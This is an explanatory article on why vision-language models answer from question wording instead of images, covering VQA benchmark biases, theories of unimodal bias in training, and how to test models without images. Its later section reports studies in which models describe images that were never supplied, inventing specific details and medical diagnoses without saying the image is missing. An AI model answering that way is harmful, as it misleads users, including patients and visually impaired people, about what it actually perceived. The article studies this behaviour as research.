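# When a multimodal model answers from one input instead of learning another: how it happens, how to test for it and how to correct it

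## What it means for a model to answer from the wrong input

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input, or modality. Common modalities are text, images, sound, video and sensor readings. The best-studied multimodal models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. A VLM can do well on tests of visual understanding even when its answers depend very little on the images, because it can often guess the answers from the wording of the questions and general knowledge of the world.

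The problem also occurs with inputs other than pictures. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, point to audio models that answer questions about a voice from its transcript, and to robot-control models that act without regard to their language instructions.

### The parts of a vision-language model

Most current VLMs consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model, according to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025). The encoder divides the image into a grid of small square patches (14 by 14 pixels, say) and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what is there. Developers usually start from an encoder that has already learned to match pictures with their captions. The connector, often a very small network, converts the patch vectors into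 the form in which the language model receives words. In Qwen 2.5 VL, an open family of VLMs, the patch vectors then join the word vectors in the language model's context (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) gives the usual notation. The image vectors Zᵛ and the text vectors Zᵗ form a single sequence, Z = [Zᵛ, Zᵗ], and at each step the model computes

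p(next token | answer so far, Z).

This expression does not require the probability to vary with Zᵛ. A model that returned the same probabilities for every picture would satisfy it, and would also be fairly accurate wherever the question predicts the answer. The language part of Qwen 2.5 VL began as an ordinary text model, so it had learned which answers were likely before it was trained on any pictures.

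### The guessable questions of VQA

The standard test for these models is visual question answering. A benchmark is a fixed set of images, questions and accepted answers, and a model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, date the first such dataset to 2014. That dataset, DAQUAR, had only 1,449 images, according to *Visual Question Answering using Deep Learning* (2019). The first large one came a year later, when Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs.

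Crowd workers wrote the questions in the VQA dataset to stump an imaginary "smart robot" and were instructed to ask only questions that required the image. Ten other workers answered each question, and a model earned full credit for an answer that at least three of them had given.

The precaution only partly worked. People scored 40.8% when they saw only the questions and 83.3% when they also saw the photographs, a gain of 42.5 points. A neural network trained on the questions alone scored 50.4%, and a version that also received the photographs scored 57.8%, a gain of 7.4 points. On questions whose answer is a number, the photographs raised the network's score only from 34.7% to 36.8%.

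It is also odd that the network without pictures beat the people without pictures. General knowledge can hardly explain that. But the network had practised on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same pool of workers, and had absorbed their habits. (Part of the gap may be a matter of format: the network chose among the 1,000 commonest answers, while people typed freely and lost credit for unusual wording.)

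*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that a model could answer "yes" to every question in the VQA dataset that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest, and be right 87% of the time. "Tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". One cause is that workers wrote the questions while looking at the photographs. People rarely ask about a clock tower when the picture has none, so the answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time.

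Another cause is regularity in the world itself. To build a second version of the dataset from balanced image pairs, Goyal and colleagues asked workers to pick, from 24 similar photographs, one that would change the answer to a given question. The workers found no such photograph for 22% of the questions. A typical example was "What color is the banana?", because bananas of any colour but yellow were too rare.

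### Prior, shortcut, bias, grounding

A *language prior* is the probability a model assigns to each answer based on the question's wording and what it learned in training, without the image. For the banana, the most likely answer under this prior is "yellow". The prior is written p(answer | question), rather than p(answer | question, image). Having one is not a defect, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) notes that relying on language heuristics does no harm for some tasks.

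A *modality shortcut* is a way for a model to get the right answer from one input without learning or using another input that its designers meant it to use. The shortcut is in the data. It can cause *unimodal bias*, a jointly trained model's tendency to rely on one input and to learn the others late, poorly or never. The same phenomenon, or nearly the same, also goes by other names, and *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) lists "greedy learning", "modality competition", "modality laziness" and "modality underutilization".

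An answer is *grounded* when it depends on the evidence in the input that the question is about. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) supplies the working criterion that a reliable model changes its answer when an edit to the image reverses the correct answer, and keeps it when the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Much of the literature uses the word more narrowly. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, for example, define visual grounding as the ability to locate the object or region that a phrase describes. A model with that ability can draw a correct box around a banana and still report the colour bananas usually have instead of the colour in the image.

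### Four ways to be right about a banana

Suppose a photograph shows a yellow banana in a kitchen. The question is "What color is the banana?", and the model correctly answers "yellow".

The model may have answered from the image. In that case, the language model got the colour from the image patches that show the banana, and it would have written "green" if the banana had been green.

The model may also have been able to guess the answer from the question alone. If practically every banana in the benchmark is yellow, a model can answer a question about a banana's color without the picture, so the question cannot distinguish a model with excellent vision from one with none.

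A fairer benchmark would have equal numbers of yellow, green and brown bananas, so the word "banana" would no longer indicate the color and a model would need the picture to determine it. A model that ignored the picture and always answered "yellow" would still be right a third of the time, and on those items its output would be the same as that of a model that used the picture.

The remaining possibility is that the model combined coarse information from the image with an expectation. The image vectors carried enough to establish a kitchen with a fruit bowl, and bananas in fruit bowls are usually ripe. The answer then depended on the picture, but not on the banana's own pixels. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports this sort of behaviour on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether some object is in the picture. Without any image, the seven models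 tested fell to near 50%, which is chance level for such questions. But when a black rectangle completely covered an object in the photograph, one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, still answered "yes" 84% of the time, against 99% for the intact photograph, so the surroundings were mostly enough to produce the correct answer.

Sometimes a model's expectation about an image depends on a glance at the image. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B counting questions about altered pictures of familiar things, such as a pig with the wrong number of legs. The model gave the familiar count for 76% of the items with the picture and 17% without it. Seeing the picture led the model to expect the familiar count, and it answered from that expectation instead of the picture's details. So an answer that changes when the image is removed doesn't prove that the model read the relevant part.

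### Blind, or not using what was there

A model shown a green banana may still answer that it is yellow. It may have been unable to detect the colour, because the banana covered too few image patches or the encoder lost the detail. Or the colour may have been present in the model's internal vectors but had no effect on the output. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) calls the first a perceptual failure and the second a process failure. The two failures need different fixes, since a better encoder will not help a model that already has the information.

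*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model answers wrongly even though its internal vectors contain the evidence it needs. Its opening example is a model that reports a red traffic light as green. The researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, to detect whether those vectors contained evidence for a given object and its colour, material or shape, then ran it on questions the model had got wrong. They estimated that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for the probe's own mistakes. Both models are fairly small and the questions were simple, and the probe's ability to extract a colour does not guarantee that the language model could have done so. Still, forcing more attention onto the object's region corrected 25.2% of the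 errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not, a difference in the direction their account predicts.

On harder questions, the model may also take in the evidence and use it but reason badly. Ding and colleagues therefore sort each answer into five outcomes. To test perception, they ask the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in question. On some datasets they also replace the image with a written description and ask the same question, to test reasoning. The shares below are percentages of all answers.

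| Outcome | Qwen3-VL-8B, is the object present? | InternVL3.5-8B, is the object present? | Qwen3-VL-8B, counts in altered pictures | InternVL3.5-8B, counts in altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right boxes | 75.4 | 48.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Right answer, wrong boxes | 10.7 | 35.5 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Wrong answer, wrong boxes | 11.8 | 11.6 | 69.3 | 88.6 |
| Wrong answer, evidence seen but not used | 2.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 | 3.6 |
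| Wrong answer, faulty reasoning | not tested | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two models have almost the same accuracy on object presence, 86% and 84%. But more than a third of InternVL3.5-8B's answers were correct even though it failed to box the object, compared with about a tenth of Qwen3-VL-8B's. Some of that difference probably comes from InternVL3.5-8B being worse at drawing boxes. On another dataset, of small objects in large images, InternVL3.5-8B boxed the target correctly for 0.5% of the questions but answered 52.9% correctly, well above the 35.1% it scored with no image.

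The altered pictures also show that the diagnosis depends heavily on what counts as seeing. Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on these pictures count as failures to see, whereas Veikherman and colleagues found the reverse for its predecessor. The tasks differ, and requiring a full set of correct boxes is much stricter than requiring that a probe can recover a colour.

### The benchmark's fault or the model's

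A guessable question is a flaw in the benchmark. A model that disregards a picture it needs has a flaw of its own. Either can occur without the other, and a little arithmetic shows why accuracy cannot separate them. Let π be the share of items for which the expected answer happens to be the true one. Let g be the share for which the model reads the image correctly, and let it fall back on expectation for the rest. If the two are independent, then

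accuracy = g + (1 − g)π.

For the "Do you see a" questions, π is about 0.87. A model that uses the picture half the time scores 93.5%, and one that never uses it scores 87%. For "What sport is", where π is about 0.41, the same two models score 70.5% and 41%. The score depends on both π and how often the model uses the picture, so we can't work out both from the score alone. Misreading the picture also affects the score. On the "Do you see a" questions, a model that always used the picture but misread 6.5% of the pictures would also score 93.5%.

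Making the questions harder does not remove the ambiguity. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* that a difficult question can still be answerable from its text, so a low score could reflect weak reasoning just as well as weak perception.

### When the picture departs from expectation

Most bananas a model sees in everyday use are yellow, so a model that answers from expectation will usually be right about their color. Singla and colleagues call this a silent failure because an ungrounded answer looks the same as a grounded one until the correct answer depends on the image.

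How often a model then answers from expectation rather than from the image varies a good deal. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured familiar objects and asked three VLMs questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" about a blue strawberry. All three were right more than 80% of the time, only slightly less often than with normal colours. But a large, plain object in an unmistakable colour is an easy case. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) varied how much of the picture was coloured. Once an object's usual colour covered just 20% of it, the models began to report that colour for most objects, whereas people still answered "white" about 70% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed closely with people up to 10%, but between 20% and 40% it gave the colour far more often than they did. Expectation seems to affect answers most when the visual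 evidence is partial, as it often is in ordinary photographs.

Agrawal and colleagues proposed visual question answering partly as an aid for visually impaired people. Such a user asks what color a banana is because they cannot check for themselves. If the model would answer "yellow" for any banana, the user learns nothing about the one in front of them.

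## Why training favours the input that is easier to learn from

Training adjusts a model's weights only to reduce its errors on the training examples. If the wording of the questions already predicts most of the answers, the model can correct few remaining errors by learning from the images. For example, a model that answers "yellow" whenever it is asked the colour of a banana can have a very low training error.

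### How one input uses up the error

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The network answers training examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the answers are, and each weight shifts slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With the usual loss for choosing among answers, each example pushes an answer's score up or down by the difference between the probability the model gave that answer and the target probability, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. The updates to every earlier part of the network, including the image encoder, are proportional to these differences.

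In the VQA dataset, 98% of the questions that begin "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes". If "yes" and "no" are the only options, an untrained model gives each a probability of 0.5, so every example pushes the score for "yes" up or down by 0.5. The language part of the model needs only the opening words to learn to give "yes" a probability of 0.98. After that, a "yes" example pushes the score up by 0.02 and a "no" example pushes it down by 0.98. The average size of the push is now about 0.04, a thirteenth of what it was. The model could still learn from the pictures, since only they distinguish the rare "no" examples from the others, but almost all of that learning would come from 2% of the data.

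When the wording is less informative, more of the error remains. "Yes" is correct for 87% of the questions that begin "Do you see a", so the average push falls only to 0.23.

An encoder's update also depends on the weights that connect its output to the answer, which are usually small at first. As an input begins to affect the answers, these weights grow and its encoder receives larger updates, which further increase the input's effect. If an input has not yet affected the answers, its encoder receives small updates because the connecting weights are still small, and these updates shrink further as the model reduces its error using the other input.

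Images start at an additional disadvantage in visual question answering. Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* that the same image can have entirely different answers depending on the question, so an image alone predicts very little. A model can use the text to reduce its error immediately, but the image helps only once the model has begun to combine it with the text.

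### Networks that settle on one input

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) put forward the greedy learner hypothesis, that a jointly trained network comes to rely on whichever input it can learn from fastest and does not then learn to use the others. Testing this requires a measure of how much a trained network uses each input.

Their networks have two branches, one per input. Connections at several layers pass a summary of each branch to the other, and each branch makes its own prediction. After training, the researchers cut a branch off from the other input by replacing the incoming summary with its average over the training set, and checked how far the branch's accuracy fell. For a network that recognises hand gestures from ordinary colour video and from a depth camera, the "conditional utilization rate" of depth is

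u(depth | colour) = (a − a′) / a,

where a is the accuracy of the colour branch with the depth information and a′ its accuracy without it. In one such network this rate was 0.63, and the corresponding rate for colour was 0.01. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth, whereas the depth branch lost 1% without colour. The colour branch had mostly learned to pass on what came from the depth camera.

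To find out whether this was an accident of one training run, the researchers trained 60 networks on the gestures with different learning rates and random starting weights. They did the same for pictures of 3D objects seen from the front and rear (27 networks) and for pairs of handwritten digits, one coloured and one grey (80 networks). The average difference between the two rates was about 0.4 for the gestures, 0.3 for the digits and 0.1 for the objects. The two inputs are most nearly equal for the objects, where a network trained on the front view alone scored 89% and one trained on the rear view alone scored 88%.

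As a control, Wu and colleagues gave both branches identical copies of one input. The difference then averaged about zero and favoured each copy equally often. So the consistent preference came from the inputs, not the design of the network.

They also tracked how quickly the parts of the network that carried each input were learning, measured as the size of the updates relative to the weights. The imbalance in these speeds closely resembled the imbalance in how much the networks used each input. That is only a correlation, but evening out the speeds during training (one of the remedies discussed later) also made the networks use their inputs more evenly.

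The coloured digits show how much this preference can reduce accuracy. Colour strongly predicted the digit in the training data but hardly did in the test data. A network trained only on the grey images scored 99%. A network trained on both inputs scored 45%, even though it had the same grey images, because it had learned to read the colour.

This test is harsh because the researchers built the data so that the shortcut would fail. On the gestures and the objects, where the test data resembled the training data, the joint networks did slightly better than the best single-input ones, scoring 79.8% against 77.6% on gestures and 90.1% against 89.3% on objects. A network can underuse an input quite badly with almost no loss in performance until it meets data unlike its training data.

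Du and colleagues tested whether joint training harms the encoders themselves. They trained networks jointly on two inputs, froze each encoder, and trained a simple classifier on its output alone. They did the same with encoders trained on only one input from the start. The first dataset below contains video clips with sound, and the second contains clips of human actions. Optical flow records how each part of the picture moves between frames.

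| Dataset and encoder | Accuracy after joint training (%) | Accuracy after training alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound, picture | 15.6 | 23.2 |
| VGG-Sound, audio | 43.4 | 45.2 |
| UCF101, picture | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| UCF101, optical flow | 48.1 | 75.0 |

On UCF101, the picture and optical-flow encoders perform almost equally well when trained alone, but joint training lowered the optical-flow encoder's score by 27 points and the picture encoder's by little more than one. Du and colleagues suggest that a joint network first learns the most predictive features from either input and stops learning when its training error reaches zero. A network with only one input has to learn the harder features as well to reach zero error.

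Joint training can also teach a network things that separate training cannot. On some classes in VGG-Sound, the joint network was more accurate than the two single-input networks added together, which suggests it had learned to use combinations of sight and sound.

### How a small lead grows

When both branches receive copies of the same input, any preference for one branch must come from chance, such as the random starting weights. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that a small lead at the start can determine which input a simple network learns.

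The network sorts examples into K classes. Each input carries a distinctive feature for each class, along with noise. The feature is too weak to identify the class in a small share of examples, μ₁ for the first input and μ₂ for the second. Each input has its own one-layer encoder with small random weights, and the network adds the two encoders' outputs.

The first phase of the proof covers the period just after the random start. Let Γ be the best match between any neuron in an encoder and the feature of a given class. Each training step changes it by roughly

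Γ → Γ + ηAΓ^(q−1),

where η is the learning rate, A reflects the strength of the feature, and q is a whole number of at least 3 that describes how the neurons respond to weak signals. Because Γ appears with a power of at least 2, whichever encoder is ahead also grows disproportionately fast. Suppose that q is 3, A is the same for both inputs, and the two encoders start at 0.011 and 0.010. By the time the first reaches 1, the second has reached only about 0.1, so a lead of 10% has become a tenfold one. With larger q the gap is wider still.

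The second phase begins when the leading encoder's neurons respond strongly enough to produce correct answers. The loss then falls, and the other encoder no longer receives a strong enough error signal to catch up. Its Γ stays near the starting level until training has almost finished.

This happens separately for each class, so one network can learn some classes from images and others from text. Huang and colleagues found signs of this in a network that classified items from images and text. For some classes, such as "fabric", the jointly trained image encoder scored zero, although a network trained only on images recognised some of those items.

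The proof also gives the cost. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second inputs win a class, the joint network's error on new examples is approximately

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂.

This error is an average of the errors of the two single-input networks, so it cannot be below the lower of the two. Suppose the first input is uninformative in 2% of examples and the second in 6%, and the joint network learns half the classes from each. It then gets about 4% of examples wrong, twice as many as a network trained on the first input alone. A network that made full use of both inputs would in principle fail only where both were uninformative, or 0.12% of examples if the two conditions are independent. Training error falls to zero in any case, so it cannot be used to detect the problem.

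The network usually learns the stronger input more often, but there is always some chance that it learns the weaker one instead. The proof therefore qualifies the greedy learner hypothesis by showing that speed of learning makes an outcome likely, but chance can still reverse it. The proof also assumes that encoders start from random weights, and Huang and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help because a pretrained encoder already has useful features.

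### How long the second input goes unlearned

Some networks do learn the second input, but only after a delay. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* calculates this delay for networks whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. Such networks can represent only straight-line relationships, but they still learn in stages because an input's total effect is the product of the weights in successive layers.

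The length of the delay depends on where the network combines its inputs. In early fusion, the network combines them in the first layer, and they share all the layers after it. In late fusion, each input has its own layers, and the network adds the results only at the end. Intermediate fusion combines the inputs at a layer in between.

In a two-layer network with early fusion, the inputs share the second layer. As the network learns from input A, the weights in that layer grow, which also makes the updates for input B larger. The network therefore learns from both inputs at almost the same time.

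With late fusion, learning from A reduces the error but does not enlarge B's weights. The network reaches a plateau where A explains as much of the output as it can and B still has almost no effect. This plateau lies near a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat but not at its minimum. The network stays there until B's weights have grown enough for the loss to start falling again.

The delay follows from how fast each input's weights grow. Let y be the output the network should produce, and let S_yA be the average product of y and the input x_A. This is a covariance (all the averages are zero), so it also depends on the scale of the numbers. S_yB is the same quantity for input B, S_AA describes the variation within A, and S_AB describes how A and B vary together. From a small starting size u₀, the weights for A grow exponentially at a rate set by S_yA, and the network learns A at time

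t_A = (τ / |S_yA|) ln(1/u₀),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate and the bars denote the size of a quantity. By then B has completed only a fraction |S_yB| / |S_yA| of the same exponential climb. It also climbs more slowly from here on, because A now predicts some of what B would have predicted. The covariance between B and the remaining error is no longer S_yB but S_yB − S_yA S_AA⁻¹ S_AB. Dividing the rest of the climb by this lower rate gives the ratio of the two learning times:

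t_B / t_A = 1 + (|S_yA| − |S_yB|) / |S_yB − S_yA S_AA⁻¹ S_AB|.

For example, let y = x_A + 3x_B, with a variance of 4 for x_A and 1 for x_B. If the inputs are uncorrelated, S_yA is 4 and S_yB is 3, so the network learns A first, even though B accounts for 9 of the 13 units of variance in y and A for only 4. The table shows what happens as the correlation between the inputs rises.

| Correlation between A and B | S_yA | S_yB | What remains of S_yB once the network has learned A | t_B / t_A | Weight on A at the plateau (true value 1) | Share of variance in y still unexplained at the plateau |
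|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.75 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 0.57 | 9.07 | 2.35 | 7% |

The network learns A first here only because A's values are larger. If someone recorded B in units half the size, its values would double, S_yB would rise from 3 to 6 in the uncorrelated case, and the network would learn B first, even though the inputs would contain the same information. The paper's name for learning the less useful input first is "superficial modality preference".

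Correlation lengthens the delay because the network can use A in place of B. At a correlation of 0.9, the network gives A more than twice its proper weight during the plateau. This leaves only 7% of the variance in the output unexplained, so the network has little error from which to learn B. If the two inputs were perfectly correlated, B would be redundant and the network would never learn it. Questions and images in the VQA dataset are correlated in a similar way, as in the clock tower example.

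Adding layers to a late-fusion network slows learning from both inputs by the same factor, so the ratio of their learning times stays the same. Moving the point of fusion changes that ratio. The researchers tested this on five-layer nonlinear networks that received two images of handwritten digits, one of which might have noise added. As fusion moved from the first layer to the last, the ratio rose from 1.3 to 6.4. In convolutional networks, a type designed for images, it rose from 1.04 to 2.5.

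### When the delay becomes permanent

Given enough data and time, a late-fusion linear network leaves the plateau and learns both inputs. With too little data, there may be no good point at which to stop training. The researchers trained a network with two inputs of 50 numbers each on either 700 examples or 70. With 700, the error on new examples fell along with the training error, and the trained network did better than one with a single input.

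With 70 examples, the late-fusion network began to overfit A during the plateau. It fitted accidental patterns in the few examples it had, so its error on new examples rose while its training error barely changed. The usual precaution is to stop training when the error on new examples is lowest. Here that point came just after the network had learned A but before it had learned B, so stopping made the bias permanent. Continuing to train until the network had learned B left it overfitted to A, and possibly worse than a network with only one input. An early-fusion network avoided this problem because it had learned both inputs before overfitting began.

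In a linear model, each input adds its own contribution to the output. Visual question answering requires the inputs to interact, because a question about a banana determines which part of the picture matters. Nonlinear networks followed the predicted learning times closely when the task was linear, but early fusion lost its advantage on a harder task. In that task, one input was a number and the other was a pair of signs, and the network had to add the number to a value that depended on whether the signs differed. Late-fusion networks always learned this, but early-fusion networks sometimes failed and used only the number.

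Nonlinear networks may also be unable to recover from relying on one input early in training. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, split each picture into halves, fed them to separate branches of a network and blurred the right half for the first part of training. They then trained the network on sharp pictures for 180 more rounds. If the blurring had lasted long enough, the neurons in the last layer before the classifier responded only to the left half, even though both halves were now equally good. Unlike a deep linear network, which eventually abandons such an early solution, the nonlinear networks kept it.

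Accuracy fell modestly on pictures, because half a picture is often enough to identify the object. It fell more on a video task where the network had to compare two frames to recognise an action. Pairing frames from unrelated videos for a period early in training reduced final accuracy by up to 20%. When the network first trained to reconstruct hidden patches of the frames, the same mismatched pairs did little harm.

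The inputs in these experiments were equally informative, so timing alone was enough to make the networks neglect one of them. Kleinman and colleagues infer that networks pretrained separately on text and images may never learn to combine them properly. But they did not test that case, and the image encoders in most VLMs have already been trained on captioned images.

Besides a shortage of error, neglect may also come from neurons that several inputs share after fusion, as Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*. If a neuron carries useful features of one input together with noise from another, the network cannot suppress the noise without losing the useful features. The noise then masks what the second input could contribute. With encoders of equal width, the paper's lower bound on the proportion of shared neurons is a half for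 two inputs and three quarters for four.

They tested this on hospital records containing several kinds of data. The encoder of the neglected input learned less when it trained only through the fusion layers than when it also trained directly on the task, and the gap widened as they added inputs. The same would happen if the other inputs had already reduced the error that the encoder learns from. They found more specific support when they added noise to the weakest input during training, which noticeably harmed existing models. Their main theorems assume that every feature carries the same amount of unique information about the answer, which is unlikely to be true of real inputs.

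### Starting from a trained language model

Most of the networks described so far began learning from all their inputs at the same time, but a typical VLM already has a language prior before it is trained on any images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a study from Meta and the University of Oxford published in August 2026, tests what difference this makes. Most of its models have 2.3 billion parameters and learn to predict text and to describe and generate images.

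In the first experiment, every model trained on a trillion tokens. The researchers varied the amount of pure text at the start from zero to 800 billion tokens, in steps of 200 billion, and the rest was half text and half image data. The later the images entered, the worse the models did at generating images, answering general questions about pictures, reading text and charts, and judging spatial relations. Extra text at the start improved language scores somewhat, but the gains had nearly stopped by 600 billion tokens.

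But the models that started training on images later were also trained on fewer of them. A model trained on images from the start had 500 billion tokens of image data, and one that started on images after 800 billion tokens of text had 100 billion. The experiment therefore can't show whether the timing or the amount of image data caused the decline.

In a second experiment, the researchers took language models that had trained on 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text and trained each on the same further 200 billion tokens, half text and half image data. Each model had separate internal layers for image tokens, and these always started from random weights. They ran one version of the experiment with image description and another with image generation.

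They made four measurements, and all of them fell as the initial period of text training grew longer:

- the strength of the signals in the image layers during training;
- the strength of those signals when the finished model processed an image;
- the size of the vectors for the special tokens that mark where an image begins and ends;
- the share of attention that went to image patches, from the text when the model described a picture and from other patches when it generated one.

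The paper calls this pattern "vision laziness" and suggests that a well-trained language model can reduce the error from text alone, so training develops the image layers less. This is the same mechanism as in the smaller networks, except that the language model has already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of text. The measurements fit that account but don't establish it, because later layers can amplify a weak signal, and a model that gives an image less attention may still extract what it needs. Finding out whether the answers depend less on the image requires tests that change or hide parts of it.

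The researchers also tried training on text, image description and image generation one after another, in all six orders. No order performed as well on the visual tasks as joint training, even when the model kept seeing some of the earlier data. Putting images first did not solve the problem, which suggests that some of the harm from training in stages is ordinary forgetting rather than an effect specific to language.

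In the largest and fairest comparison, the researchers trained two models with 13.5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, one with images throughout and one with images only after 60% of training. They packed the second model's images more densely into the remaining 40%, so that both models received the same amount of image data.

| Test scores at 13.5 billion parameters | Images from the start | Images after 60% of training |
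|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 51.50 | 49.89 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | 38.90 | 37.03 |
| Reading text and charts | 25.15 | 26.22 |
| Vision-centred questions | 50.14 | 49.50 |
| Average of the four | 41.42 | 40.66 |
| Language tests | 52.86 | 51.78 |

With equal image data, the average gap between the models is less than one point, and each model was trained only once. The model that was given images late did better at reading text and charts, which is a demanding visual skill. It did worse on tests with no images, and it was furthest behind on questions that need outside knowledge. If its only weakness were in using images, we would expect the largest gap on the vision-centred questions. Introducing images late seems to have made the model slightly worse overall, and much of the steep decline in the first experiment probably came from training on fewer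 images.

The same study also found that training on text can improve a model's visual skills. The researchers fixed the image data at 50 billion tokens and mixed in between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text from the beginning. Each increase in text improved every group of visual skills, and the relative gains were especially large in knowledge and in reading text and charts.

Some of that improvement may be better guessing, since a model that knows more can answer more questions without the picture. More text also meant more training overall. But the models also got better at generating images without any text prompt, where a language prior about answers to questions doesn't help. So the text seems to have also improved how the models represented images.

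Another set of runs kept the total at a trillion tokens, so adding text meant removing image data. When text rose from 10% to 70% of the total, image-description data fell from 45% to 15%, yet the average score on visual questions rose from 32.7 to 38.1. At 90% text, the score fell to 35.8.

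## Running the model without the image

The easiest way to check how far a model's benchmark score depends on images is to run the same questions again without them and compare the two accuracies. This test requires no new pictures, no new answers and no access to the model's internals.

The comparison depends on several choices that seem minor: what to send in place of the image, whether to tell the model that the image is missing, how to count refusals, and what score to expect from guessing alone. On some benchmarks, these choices determine whether a model appears to need the images.

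### What to send in place of the image

The simplest option is to send the question alone. Some models expect an image, so testers often send a blank white, black or grey one, or random noise. Testers can also bypass the image encoder. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaces the patch vectors with zeros, random numbers or the vector for a space character. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), an audit of chest X-ray models, tested them with no image, with noise and with a photograph of a cat.

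These substitutes can give different results. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), models chose a control action from pictures of a road. SmolVLM, a small open model, kept the same action for 90% of the pictures when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but for only 10% when there was no image. The grey-rectangle result suggests that SmolVLM reacted to having a picture and hardly at all to its content, but a tester who only removed the image would conclude that it depended heavily on the content. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B kept its original action for 40% of the pictures under all three substitutes. It is safer to test with more than one substitute and report each score separately.

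A model's output also varies from run to run. In the same study, Kimi K3 chose a different action on 79% of repeats with the identical picture, so a different action after removing the picture was not evidence that the model had used it.

The two runs should also use the same settings. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 visual tasks with the images at its highest reasoning effort, and 2 of 85 without them. But the run without images had reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.5 also solved only 2 of 85 with the images at that setting. The gap between 9 and 2 therefore reflects reasoning effort. The two scores with reasoning off are too close to zero for the test to detect any contribution from the images.

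### Whether to tell the model

Many models answer as though they had the image if nobody mentions that it is missing. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures that did not exist, with ten questions in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and number plates. They sent each question as plain text with no further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether the reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the percentage of replies that did neither.

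Every model tested had an average rate above 60%, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The replies were often very specific. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. Benchmark prompts often include an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, and adding one raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%.

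The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Each prompt falsely said that one image was attached. The model often answered "normal", but overall it more often diagnosed a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an image failed to upload in a hospital, the model could return a diagnosis like these without warning that the image was missing.

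The mirage rate is a loose measure. Asadi and colleagues define a mirage as a description of something that isn't there, but their judge checked only for a caveat, so it also counted confident replies in general terms. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models over 19,004 samples. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used blank and mismatched images and did not count replies that correctly described a mismatched image. It reports rates of 45% to 88% for unmodified models. The behaviour is common in these studies, but they count it differently, so their rates can't be used to rank models across studies.

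Telling the model that the image is missing changes its accuracy as well as how candid it is. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 twice without images on the multiple-choice benchmarks MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (university subjects). The first prompt didn't mention the missing image, while the second said that the image "has been removed for this question" and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the second prompt. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and tied in 2.

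Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that assumes it has the image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when openly guessing. That may be right, but the added instruction also asked GPT-5.1 to write out its reason, and they made the comparison on only this model. Whatever the explanation, it is better to run the model without a warning when looking for questions that can be answered from the text alone, because a warning can make the benchmark look less guessable than it is.

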